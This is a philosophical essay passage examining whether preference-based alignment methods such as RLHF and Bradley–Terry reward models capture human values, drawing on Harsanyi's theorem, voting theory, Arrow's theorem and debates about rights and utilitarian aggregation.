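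Preference comparisons alone would not give a model a grasp of cruelty. Defenders of preference training can reasonably reply that developers collect many thousands of comparisons, some of which would separate cruelty from joking, and that modern systems start from language models trained on text that uses the word "cruel" in countless contexts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that language models often use evaluative adjectives appropriately, and a model with a decent grasp of cruelty needs only a few comparisons to learn that annotators dislike it. But the model acquired that grasp from what people have written about cruelty.

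John McDowell argued that no list of neutral features could replace the concept of cruelty. In his view, an outsider who didn't grasp the point of calling things cruel could not predict which new acts people would call cruel, since those acts may have nothing else in common. Philosophers still dispute this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related point about helpfulness, which isn't a visible feature of an action. To judge whether an action was helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it.

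Thick concepts can also express bad reasons. Villagers who call a woman "unchaste" express dislike of her conduct and also give a reason, which may be a prejudice. But she can dispute that reason in a way that she could not dispute a low score.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers to find out how alignment researchers understand values. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The reviewers classed the treatment of values as thin in 66% of the papers and thick in only 3%, but these two figures are shaky because the reviewers agreed about thin and thick only 53% of the time. The sample also came from papers that cite at least one of four well-known works closely associated with training on human feedback, so many of them were likely to discuss preferences.

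### The same verdict on different grounds

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested whether language models that reach the same moral verdicts as people also give the same reasons. They selected 500 short cases from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral questions, with 100 from each of five areas. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, and so did seven models. Three of the models were leading commercial systems (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) and four were smaller open ones.

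The leading models matched the majority verdict of the human annotators in 88% to 89% of cases, and the annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. Judged only by their verdicts, the models would seem like reasonably typical annotators.

In the cases about everyday morality, anyone who judged an act wrong also had to choose which one or more of ten principles it violated, such as those against harming people, deceiving them or breaking promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. If one cites harm and disrespect and the other cites harm and deception, they share one principle out of three, so the overlap is 0.33.

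The average overlap in principles between a person and a model was 0.35, only slightly lower than the 0.42 between two annotators. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence that the models reach human verdicts on inhuman grounds. The leading models were much closer to one another, at 0.69. The figure of 0.35 also includes the smaller models, so it does not show exactly how far the leading ones were from people.

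Low overlap does not necessarily mean that people disagree, because an act can be harmful, disrespectful and dishonest at once, and two people who mention different aspects of it may accept each other's reasons. Still, the result shows how little we can infer from a verdict about the reasons for it, even when both judges are human.

The annotators and models differed more clearly in the cases about duties and excuses. In one, someone asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he answers, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across these cases, the annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38%, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The annotators also cited promise-keeping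 more than any other principle here, and the models cited it much less.

The annotators' reason seems the better one at the toll booth because, unlike the wrongness of theft, it would apply equally to a driver who said he had just washed his car. But the models probably would have rejected that excuse too, so the reasons they select may not produce their verdicts. Machidon and colleagues give the same caution, and treat the reasons as ones the models express rather than as evidence of how the models work.

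The human majority isn't always a safe standard, either. In one case, a man says he deserves recommendations from a customer because he sold him a nice truck. All three annotators found this reasonable, but the leading models did not. The models' judgement has some merit, since the customer has already paid for the truck. Machidon and colleagues do not treat the majority view as the moral truth, and they acknowledge that all five annotators came from a broadly Central European background. The companies behind the three leading models have since released newer ones, which may give different reasons.

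### Cars that act like heroes

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which human feedback led a system away from the verdicts of a moral theory. They wrote 200 scenarios in which a self-driving car cannot avoid a collision and must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. For each scenario they worked out a "utilitarian" answer, the one that injured the fewest pedestrians. They then showed two raters pairs of outcomes, asked which was more ethically appropriate, and trained the system on the answers with a Bradley–Terry reward model.

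The system trained on human feedback gave the utilitarian answer in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When Mbrice and colleagues removed the feedback and trained the system directly on a reward they had designed, it gave that answer in 90.3%. They report that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the system learned to do the same. They conclude that RLHF learns ethics "as humans live it" and not as philosophers define it.

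The experiment is too small to support a conclusion about humans. There were two raters, both college students, and Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their findings concern this pair. The system may not have learned what the pair valued, either. It never swerved left, although that was the utilitarian answer in half of the scenarios and swerving left is not morally objectionable in itself. Mbrice and colleagues deny that this behaviour was a malfunction, but they also describe the reward model as fitting noise in the ratings, which would explain the behaviour better than heroism does.

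Suppose, though, that the raters really did prefer heroic cars. Mbrice and colleagues call this a bias, and compare it to the well-documented tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. A utilitarian would agree. Other philosophers think that tendency is partly correct, because steering a car into a bystander does something to her that failing to save somebody does not do to them. The figure of 42.5% measures how often the system agreed with the utilitarian answers. It measures error only if those answers were right, so it can't be used to settle the disagreement.

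There is some reason to doubt that they were. The answers counted injured pedestrians and ignored the people in the car, which no utilitarian would do. If only pedestrians count, a choice that spared two of them by killing four passengers would have been correct.

The raters may have been mistaken. When a driver steers into a wall to save a child, people admire her for giving up her own life. A self-driving car that does the same gives up the lives of its passengers, who may not have agreed to it. If the raters chose the wall because it seemed brave, they were attributing courage to something that had nothing to lose. They might change their minds if someone pointed this out. The reward model received only their choices, so it could not distinguish a preference based on that confusion from one based on a considered view about who should bear the risk.

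## What adding up preferences does

People's preferences differ, so a machine that acts for all of them needs some way to combine their preferences. Preference utilitarians add them up. A record of preferences doesn't entail that anyone should do this, and one could instead take a vote or put the worst-off person first. The best-known argument for adding comes from Harsanyi, the economist whose account of well-being Russell follows.

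### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a planner who ranks the options open to a whole society. He proved that if the planner meets some modest-looking conditions, she must rank them by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the assumptions compactly:

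1. Each individual's ranking of lotteries meets the consistency conditions of expected utility theory.
2. The planner's ranking of lotteries meets them too.
3. The planner respects unanimity. If nobody ranks lottery A below lottery B, neither does she, and if in addition somebody strictly prefers A, so does she.

The lotteries come with fixed probabilities, so the theorem also takes it for granted that everyone agrees how likely each outcome is. Given all this, there are positive weights a₁ to aₙ such that the planner always prefers the lottery with the higher value of

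W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where uᵢ is the lottery's expected utility for person i.

To see why, suppose a town can build a music school, which would raise Anna's utility from 0 to 10 and leave Ben's at 0, or a football pitch, which would do the reverse. It could also build a youth centre, which would raise both to 5. Tossing a coin between the school and the pitch gives each of them an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and the centre. By unanimity, the planner must be indifferent too. But she also follows expected utility theory, so for her the coin toss is worth half the value of the school plus half the value of the pitch. The centre must therefore be worth the same, with nothing extra for benefiting both people. By the same reasoning, applied to other probabilities and more people, the planner must value every option by a weighted sum of individual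 utilities.

This result is striking because none of the assumptions involves adding, but two of them can be disputed. After the coin toss, one of the two will have 10 and the other nothing, so someone who thinks equality matters in itself will prefer the centre. Greaves notes that this gives them a principled reason to reject unanimity about lotteries. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to requiring the planner to follow expected utility theory. Suppose the town can't afford the centre, and the planner thinks the school and the pitch equally good. The theory then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving Anna her school, although many people would think the coin toss fairer to Ben.

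The assumption of shared beliefs also matters. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, describe a result that the philosopher John Broome calls the probability agreement theorem. Roughly, if people's tastes vary enough and they disagree about probabilities, no planner can both respect unanimity and follow expected utility theory. Unanimity is also less persuasive when beliefs differ. Anna may want a new road because she hopes for more visitors and expects the road to bring them, while Ben wants it because he hopes for fewer and expects it to take them elsewhere. At least one of them is wrong about how the road will affect visitor numbers.

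### Weights, units and what utility measures

Even if we grant every assumption, the theorem does not determine the weights. A planner who counted Anna's utility a thousand times as heavily as Ben's would satisfy all the assumptions. Giving the two equal weights has no definite meaning until she decides how a unit of Anna's utility compares with a unit of Ben's. A person's choices among lotteries do not fix the unit of their utility, just as the facts about temperature do not determine whether to use Celsius or Fahrenheit. If the planner halves all Ben's utilities and doubles his weight, she gets the same ranking as before.

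People compare gains between persons all the time. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) gives the example of having a ticket to a Mozart concert he can't attend and wondering which of his friends would enjoy it most. A utilitarian needs to compare gains like these, but doesn't need to know which friend is happier overall. Harsanyi thought that the same psychological laws explain everyone's tastes, given their genes, education and experience, so a guess about a friend's enjoyment can be meaningful even if it is wrong. He admitted that he might be unable to judge some cases, such as people who claim to get great pleasure from a very esoteric kind of abstract art. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng also defends such comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, drawing on Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, which could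 serve as a common unit.

Harsanyi and Ng seem right that these comparisons make sense. A broken leg is plainly worse for one person than a mosquito bite is for another. But we can't make these comparisons from people's preferences alone. From Anna's and Ben's preferences we can learn what she would risk for her music school and what he would risk for his pitch, but not who would gain more. Ng's unit measures happiness, which Harsanyi distinguished from preference satisfaction. One could instead set everyone's worst option at 0 and their best at 1, but then someone choosing between two shirts would count as having as much at stake as someone choosing between life and death.

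Amartya Sen and John Weymark also questioned whether these utilities measure anything a utilitarian should want to add. Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate this doubt by supposing that a person's well-being is the cube of the utility in the theorem. In the town, the school would then give Anna a well-being of 1,000, while the centre would give her and Ben 125 each. If the planner gives their utilities equal weight, she is indifferent between the projects, since the utilities from each add up to 10, but the school produces four times as much well-being. The utility totals don't reflect this difference because Anna and Ben are cautious, and would each accept a certain well-being of 125 in place of an even chance of 1,000. Their utilities reflect their attitude to risk as well as how much they stand to benefit.

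Greaves defends Harsanyi and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory, the word "well-being" did not refer to one exact quantity. People could say that one outcome was better for Anna than another, but "eight times as much better" had no settled meaning, and Harsanyi was entitled to supply one. This clears him of the charge of confusing two quantities, but it does not explain why Anna's and Ben's caution about gambles should affect how the town divides its money.

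Greaves also points out that the theorem does not have to be about preferences. The individual rankings could instead be of what is better for each person, whatever makes it better. An objective list theorist could use the theorem to argue for adding up goods such as friendship and knowledge. So even if Harsanyi's argument for adding succeeds, it does not support the claim that preferences are the right thing to add.

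### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had offered a different argument in 1953, which leads to equal weights. Imagine choosing a policy for a society of n people without knowing which of them you are. You have the same chance of being each one, and if you turn out to be Ben, you will have Ben's tastes as well as his circumstances. If you follow expected utility theory, you will choose the policy with the highest value of

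(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

which is the average utility. Harsanyi thought that this is how a person chooses when she is sympathetic to everyone and favours nobody, and that a moral judgement is a choice of this kind.

The weights are equal because Harsanyi made the chances equal, which he did because he thought that morality is impartial. That is a good reason, but it is a moral one and does not come from anyone's preferences about policies. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but argued that people who did not know their place in society would refuse to gamble on it. They would first secure equal liberties and fair opportunities, and then make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Harsanyi replied that giving absolute priority to the worst off would have extreme consequences. The two could have disagreed in this way about the same society, with the same preferences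 in it.

The argument also needs a common unit. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, considers a cricket enthusiast and a baseball fan going to a match together. To choose the match impartially, you have to compare being the cricket enthusiast at a baseball game with being the baseball fan at a cricket match. Each fan's preferences fix only their own scale, and the unit of each scale is arbitrary. Hammond shows that if you make one person's unit large enough, that person's preferences always prevail, even though you have an equal chance of being either fan. He proposes that you also choose between different probabilities of being each fan. Your willingness to trade one chance for the other then determines the units. This solves the formal problem, but the units now depend on which life you would rather have in which circumstances, and neither fan's preferences settle that.

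### How a reward model counts votes

AI developers have much less information than Harsanyi's planner, since they see only annotators' choices between pairs of answers. When the annotators disagree, fitting one set of Bradley–Terry scores to all their choices works as a voting rule.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that under ideal conditions, where developers have unlimited comparisons and can give every answer its own score, the scores fitted to people's preferences rank answers by Borda score, a measure taken from a voting method. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative.

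Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose the model predicts that an answer wins less often on average than it does. Raising that answer's score would improve the fit, so the fit is best only when every answer's predicted win rate equals its actual one. Since all the answers face the same rivals, a higher score means a higher predicted win rate. The order of the scores must therefore match the order of the actual win rates.

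Suppose five people compare three answers. Three of them rank A first, B second and C third, and the other two rank B first, C second and A third. An answer earns one point each time someone prefers it to one of its rivals, which means two points for a first place and one for a second:

- A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points.
- B gets (3 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 7 points.
- C gets 2 × 1 = 2 points.

B wins when C is an option. If C is removed, A wins without anyone changing their mind, because three people prefer A to B and two prefer B to A.

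With C included, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B about 0.31 above A, which implies that 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do. No set of scores could match all the choices these five people make. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) makes the general point that fitting the formula may not recover people's preferences if those preferences lack the structure it assumes.

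Training then widens the gap. If a language model gives A and B equally often before being trained at strength 5, as in the earlier example, it will come to give B about 4.6 times as often as A with C among the answers, but A about 7.6 times as often as B without C.

Either winner is reasonable. B is everyone's first or second choice, while two of the five put A last, so someone who wants an answer nobody much minds has reason to choose B. Someone who thinks the majority should get its way will choose A. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and that critics say this rewards blandness.

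Developers can switch between these outcomes without noticing, because the step that does it looks like routine data cleaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems use only the majority's choice between each pair of answers and discard the minority's as noise. Fitting scores to the majority choices ranks answers by how many rivals they beat, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats both B and C by three to two, so A wins, though it loses when the minority's choices are kept.

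Real reward models depart from the ideal conditions, which can make matters worse. They score each answer from features it shares with other answers, instead of scoring it independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that simple models of this kind can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first, which cannot happen under any standard voting rule.

### What comparisons leave out

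A vote for an answer counts the same however much the voter cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college, whose customers are mostly well off. The developers ask whether customers want to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for students from low-income families, and most would rather read something else. Suppose four in five customers each lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information, and the rest each gain 20. On average customers gain 3.2 units, but they reject the information in 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

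Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A student who would gain 20 units and one who would gain 200 both choose the grant information practically every time, so their choices look the same even though the two gains produce very different averages. Any support Harsanyi's theorem gives to adding utilities therefore doesn't extend to RLHF, which does not in general rank answers by their total utility. That isn't always a fault, because catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn.

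The same rule applies when annotators judge by different criteria, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did for helpfulness and harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on those comparisons and tested them with jailbreaks, which are requests written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 3.7% of cases. A model trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons did so in 25.1% of cases, because a harmful answer can score highly by being helpful.

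They then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. The harmful answer now ranked higher in only 13.4% of cases, and the model was nearly as good as before at recognising helpful answers. The improvement came from changing the rule so that an answer ranks low if it does very badly on either criterion. This is probably a better rule for harmful requests, but in the Pell Grant case it might let a few customers who strongly disliked the information keep it from everyone.

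### Near-duplicate answers

In the example with five people, C might be a clumsier paraphrase of B, which would explain why all five rank it just below B. Without C, A beats B by three to two. Adding C makes B the winner, because all five people prefer B to C while only three prefer A to C. An answer can therefore win because someone has included an inferior copy of it.

This matters for language models because they write most of the answers that annotators compare, and a model can produce the same answer in dozens of wordings. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard way of fitting rewards is sensitive to near-duplicates, however close the copies are. In an experiment, they used a language model to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward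 model trained on the original descriptions scored those about romance highest on average. When they added near-copies of some descriptions, those about art scored highest on average.

The experiment used simulated annotators and one deliberately chosen request, and Procaccia and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common the problem is in practice. They also offer a remedy, which gives an answer less weight if many others resemble it. With this change, adding the copies left the average scores for the three topics roughly the same. But somebody has to choose how to measure resemblance. A tourist would treat two differently worded descriptions of the Louvre as near-duplicates, but a poet might not.

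### Arrow's theorem

The Borda rule's faults suggest looking for a rule without any. But in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that only a dictatorship can meet one natural set of conditions. A dictatorship here is a rule on which the group strictly prefers whatever one particular person strictly prefers. In its standard form, the theorem is about rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a single consistent ranking for the group, and it adds two conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too. And the group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

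Majority voting on each pair of options satisfies both conditions but does not always produce a consistent ranking. If one person ranks A above B above C, a second ranks B above C above A, and a third ranks C above A above B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Borda rule always produces a ranking, so it must violate independence. In the example with five people, suppose A's three supporters move C above B but keep A first. Nobody has changed how they rank A against B, but the scores are now 6 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, and A has overtaken B. A's supporters would therefore gain by pretending to like C more than they do. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators who want to influence a model can have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

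Arrow's theorem therefore applies to a reward model that ranks answers by Borda score, and to any replacement that also uses only rankings. It does not show that collective decisions are impossible, or that all rules are equally bad. Independence is the condition most open to dispute. It forbids a rule from using the fact that two of the five people rank A below even C, which may indicate how much they dislike A.

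The theorem also does not cover rules that use more information than rankings or that produce something other than a ranking. Harsanyi's sum is not covered because it uses the sizes of people's gains and losses, which someone then has to compare. Rules that choose an answer by lottery are not covered either. Halpern and colleagues describe one such method, Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a majority comparison. When three equal groups of annotators disagree in a circle, like the three people above, it would give each answer a third of the time. That seems fair for restaurant recommendations but less sensible for advice about whether to take a drug.

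### Who chooses the rule

The five people have the same preferences in all these examples, but the winner depends on how we combine them. Anyone who defends a winner has to appeal to an idea of fairness, such as that a majority should prevail, or that it is better to choose something everyone can live with. Even if we knew everyone's utilities perfectly, we would still have to decide how to combine them, and choosing between adding and multiplying means deciding how much equality matters. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Someone who multiplies utilities prefers the first answer, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

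Preferentists can fairly reply that any group that acts together needs some rule for making decisions. Parliaments and appeal courts have one, and a committee of moral philosophers writing principles for a machine would need one too. Refusing to pick a rule does not help, because the machine will then act on whatever default its developers left in place.

This reply is correct, and it answers people who object to RLHF merely because it imposes a rule. But it doesn't support the constitutive claim that preferences are what make an act right. If two rules give different verdicts on the same preferences, something besides those preferences must make one verdict right. A preference utilitarian can say that the right rule is to add utilities with equal weight on a particular common scale, but she must then defend the weights and the scale as moral principles.

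She might prefer to let people choose the rule. If the five people voted on it, A's three supporters would want majority rule and the other two would want the Borda rule, so majority rule would win three to two. But someone has to decide which rules go on the ballot, and adding a third rule could change the result, just as adding C did.

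## Rights, prejudice and the limits of adding up

Suppose a machine's designers settle these questions and decide to add up preference satisfaction, with equal weights and a common unit. Tasioulas's example of the Christians and the lions shows what this can permit. Say that a Christian loses 1,000,000 units of satisfaction by being killed and each spectator gains 1 unit by watching. A preference utilitarian will forbid the killing if there are 50,000 spectators, because it produces a net loss of 950,000 units. But if there are 1,000,001 spectators, it produces a net gain of 1 unit, and she has to call it right if no alternative does better.

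No Roman arena held a million people, but someone could now broadcast the killing. If eight billion people watched, each would have to gain only slightly more than 0.000125 units. Choosing a larger figure for the Christian's loss doesn't solve the problem, because enough spectators would outweigh any finite loss.

### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls explains why adding up different people's gains and losses can seem reasonable. People often accept a loss now for a larger gain later, like a student who skips a party to study for an exam. He thinks utilitarians apply the same principle to a whole society. They imagine an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own and satisfies this combined set as far as he can.

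But the student who misses the party is the same person who passes the exam, while the Christian gets nothing from the crowd's enjoyment. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Nozick, quoted in Essential Scholars (2022), makes the same complaint. He says no "social entity" makes a sacrifice for its own good. There are only individual people, and to use one of them for the benefit of others is simply to use him. Sen and Williams compare persons in utilitarianism to petrol tanks in a study of national petrol consumption.

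Utilitarians can reply that they never supposed society was one big person. Rawls calls the impartial spectator the most natural route to utilitarianism, but not the only one, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't use it. Utilitarians know that nobody will compensate the Christian, but they think other people's gains can justify a loss without compensating for it. Most of us sometimes agree, for example when a city makes a traveller worse off by quarantining him to protect others.

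The objection therefore has to be that we may not impose some losses, such as being killed, on a person however much others would gain, not that nobody may ever lose out so that others can gain. Nozick believed there are such losses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he held that people have rights which limit what any person or group may do to them, and that these rights do not depend on any social contract. If he was right, these rights also limit what designers may have a machine do.

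Russell mentions rights when he explains why a machine can be a more thorough utilitarian than a person. He says that humans have individual rights that may conflict with an obligation to act on behalf of others, and that machines have no such rights. We don't expect people to give up their lives to save strangers, but we should require a robot to give up its existence. That seems right, but it concerns what the machine may keep for itself, while the Christian's right concerns what the machine may do to her.

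### Leaving out malice

In his essay in Sen and Williams's collection, Harsanyi excludes "all clearly antisocial preferences" from the sum, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

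Russell adopts the proposal, and his simple model of altruism shows how it would work. Write w for a person's own well-being and U for everything that person cares about. If a spectator, S, cares about a Christian, C, to some degree c, then

U(S) = w(S) + c · w(C)

A kind spectator has a positive c, and an indifferent one has a c of zero. If c is negative, the spectator gains from the Christian's loss as such, which Russell calls negative altruism. In the arena, a c of just −0.000001 is enough for a spectator to gain 1 unit when the Christian's well-being falls by 1,000,000. Harsanyi's proposal amounts to replacing every negative c with zero. The crowd's gains then disappear, and the killing produces a loss of 1,000,000 units however many people watch.

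This deals with sadists, and with a bigot who wants his neighbours driven out because he hates them, but not with a spectator who has nothing against the Christian and comes for the lions, the noise and the betting. He might enjoy the show just as much if the victim were a convincing dummy. His c is already zero and his 1 unit is part of his own well-being, so a million and one spectators like him would still outweigh the Christian.

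The proposal may also exclude too much. A slave who wants to see his owner punished is resentful, but many people would think his resentment justified. Russell has doubts about envy, and about pride, which he defines as pleasure in being better off than someone else. In slides from a talk, he listed both alongside sadism as preferences to "zero out" (Future of Life Institute, 2019). He is more cautious in his book, because he thinks both may be essential to self-esteem. He adds that someone who cares a lot about another person but also envies him is hard to distinguish from someone who cares only a little.

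A worked example shows how hard it is. Suppose Alice cares about Bob to degree 0.3, but also loses 0.2 units for each unit by which his well-being exceeds hers, and gains 0.2 for each unit by which hers exceeds his. Then

U(Alice) = w(Alice) + 0.3 · w(Bob) − 0.2 · [w(Bob) − w(Alice)] = 1.2 · w(Alice) + 0.1 · w(Bob)

A second Alice, who felt no envy or pride and cared about Bob to degree 1/12, would rank every option the same way as the first. A machine that removed envy and pride should treat the first Alice as caring about Bob to degree 0.3 and the second as caring to degree 1/12, but it could not tell from their choices which Alice it was serving.

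Harsanyi admitted that he had no general test for which preferences to exclude. He thought that the philosopher Leonard Nelson was on the right track in distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate interests, but that Nelson had given no clear criterion either.

### Leaving out preferences about other people

In 1977, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished people's personal preferences, about what they themselves get or do, from their external preferences, about what others get or do. He objected to counting external preferences, whether or not they are malicious.

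In the earlier example of a town choosing between a music school and a football pitch, Anna might gain 10 units from the school and Ben 11 from the pitch. Two neighbours would use neither, but they think people of Ben's religion deserve less than others, and each gains 1 unit if Ben doesn't get the pitch. The school now wins by 12 to 11, so Ben loses because of his neighbours' prejudice, even though he had more at stake than Anna. Dworkin argued that counting such preferences gives some people's interests extra weight, which undermines the equality that makes utilitarianism attractive.

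His rule covers cases that Harsanyi's misses. An inquisitor who wishes a heretic well might want to burn him to save his soul. This preference is about somebody else, so the rule excludes it even though it involves no malice. The rule also excludes the coherent bigot's wish to have a family expelled, whatever his motive.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues provide some independent support for a restriction of this kind. They think Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to what they call welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own welfare. They warn that the preferences developers elicit in practice can be of any kind, so adding them up need not measure total welfare or goodness.

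However, external preferences include a mother's wish that her son recover and a campaigner's wish that prisoners get a fair trial. It seems odd to ignore these wishes for being unselfish, although a defender of the rule can answer that the son's own interest in recovering already counts in full. More seriously, prejudice can also shape personal preferences. A homeowner may say that he has no view about where the newcomers should live and only wants to enjoy streets full of people like himself.

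Dworkin's rule also fails to protect the Christian if the crowd has come for the excitement, since each spectator wants his own enjoyment. It fails again in a well-known case in which five patients will die unless a surgeon kills a healthy visitor and shares out his organs. The five patients' wish to live is personal and free of malice, and together their preferences outweigh the visitor's, so a filter on preferences could protect him only by removing the wish to stay alive.

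### Protecting rights because it works

Many utilitarians would rather defend the visitor by pointing to what happens when surgeons behave like this. Russell says that a policy of taking people's organs without permission would make life intolerably insecure for everyone, so no utilitarian would consider it. This is a good argument against the policy, but a weaker one against a single surgeon who is sure that nobody will find out.

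Rule utilitarians close that gap by assessing general rules instead of single acts. Harsanyi, a rule utilitarian, illustrates the difference with a vote in which 1,000 people support a measure and 800 oppose it. An act utilitarian, who judges each act by its own consequences, will bother to vote only if she expects exactly 800 other supporters to turn out, since only then will her vote decide the result. If all the supporters reason this way, most stay home and the measure fails. Rule utilitarians ask which rule all of them should follow, so they all vote and the measure passes.

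When Harsanyi's rule utilitarian assesses a rule, she also assumes that everybody will know about it. A rule that let surgeons kill visitors in secret would therefore frighten people away from hospitals, even if no particular killing came to light. Harsanyi concluded that people's rights should withstand appeals to immediate social utility, with a few very rare exceptions.

The introduction to *The Limits of Utilitarianism* (Miller and Williams 1982) describes a similar theory that the philosopher David Lyons found in Mill. On Lyons's reading, an act is wrong if it breaks a rule that is worth enforcing despite the harm done by punishment, disapproval and guilt, not merely because another act would have produced more happiness. Some of these rules give other people rights, so a utilitarian of this kind can sincerely say that the visitor has a right not to be killed.

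The strength of that right depends on who has reason to be afraid. Anybody might visit a hospital, but a Roman who is not a Christian and has no Christian friends has little to fear from a rule that sends only Christians to the lions. Suppose the rule makes 50,000 other Christians lose 100 units each through fear. That adds 5,000,000 units to the harm done by the killing, so the crowd must now exceed six million instead of one million. The gains to a persecuting majority that feels secure can still outweigh the harm.

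R. M. Hare, whose essay also appears in Sen and Williams's collection, was willing to count every desire in proportion to its strength, including a sadist's. He thought the sadist's desire would almost never outweigh the reasons against satisfying it, because the victim usually suffers more than the sadist gains, indulging the sadist does enormous damage, and he can often find another pleasure or a cure. Other pleasures matter in the arena example too. If a chariot race would give each spectator 0.9 units, the killing adds only 0.1 units per person, and more than ten million people must watch for it to yield a higher total than the race.

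Hare accepted what his theory implied in the remaining cases. If a Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews so intensely that his desire outweighed all their suffering, then it ought to be satisfied. Hare added that no actual Nazi had such a desire. On his account, we need two levels of moral thinking. In ordinary life we should follow firm principles, such as not killing the innocent, because we lack the time, information and self-control to calculate well. Only an archangel with perfect knowledge could safely work out each case from scratch. Our intuitions come from principles that suit the cases people really meet, so Hare thought our horror at fantastic cases like the Nazi's was no evidence against his theory.

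This explains why a utilitarian might raise her children to be horrified by the arena. But a theory of what makes acts right should give the right answer for the right reason, even in cases that never occur. If, on this theory, persecuting the Jews was wrong only because the Nazis did not want it enough, the theory misdescribes why it was wrong. Rawls says that utilitarians end up treating our convictions about the priority of justice as a "socially useful illusion".

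Russell is less confident than Hare that strange cases can be set aside. Nozick imagined a "utility monster" whose pleasures and pains are so intense that total utility is highest when he gets everyone else's resources. Russell doubts that it is enough to answer that nobody like this exists, since humans are in a sense utility monsters compared with rats.

Hare's two levels also fit machines less well than people. He says the closer people come to being archangels, the more often they can risk breaking their principles in unusual cases. A highly capable machine might be better informed than any human and have no temptation to favour itself, so on Hare's view it would have less need of a firm rule against killing. Designers could still give it one because they can't be sure its calculations are sound, which is much the same reason Russell gives for letting people switch it off. That would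 be sensible, but the protection would depend on the designers' doubts about the machine and could disappear if they came to trust it.

### Where a filter gets its authority

Harsanyi and Dworkin both remove preferences before they add. De Vita asks on what basis a preference utilitarian can do this, and his question leads to the main argument against their proposals:

1. A record of preferences contains the sadist's preference as well as his victim's, and nothing in it marks the sadist's as one to ignore.
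2. Anyone who ignores it must therefore be relying on some other standard.
3. That standard is a moral one, since it determines whose wishes have a claim on us.
4. Therefore what is right depends on something besides what people prefer.

Harsanyi could reply that excluding sadistic preferences adds nothing to his theory. There must be a reason to count anyone's preferences, and his is goodwill towards the people who have them. If goodwill is why a sadist's preferences usually matter, it can also explain why his preference for help in hurting someone doesn't. Dworkin could say the same of equal respect. We count Anna's and Ben's preferences because they are equals, and it would defeat the purpose to count a neighbour's preference that we treat Ben as an inferior.

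This is a good reply to the complaint that filters are arbitrary. If I lend my neighbour tools because I wish him well, I can refuse him a crowbar for a burglary without changing my principles. But anyone who gives this reply accepts the argument's conclusion, because on this view preferences matter for the sake of something else, which can overrule them. Sen and Williams observe that someone who values personal preferences above external ones has already stopped judging outcomes by satisfaction alone.

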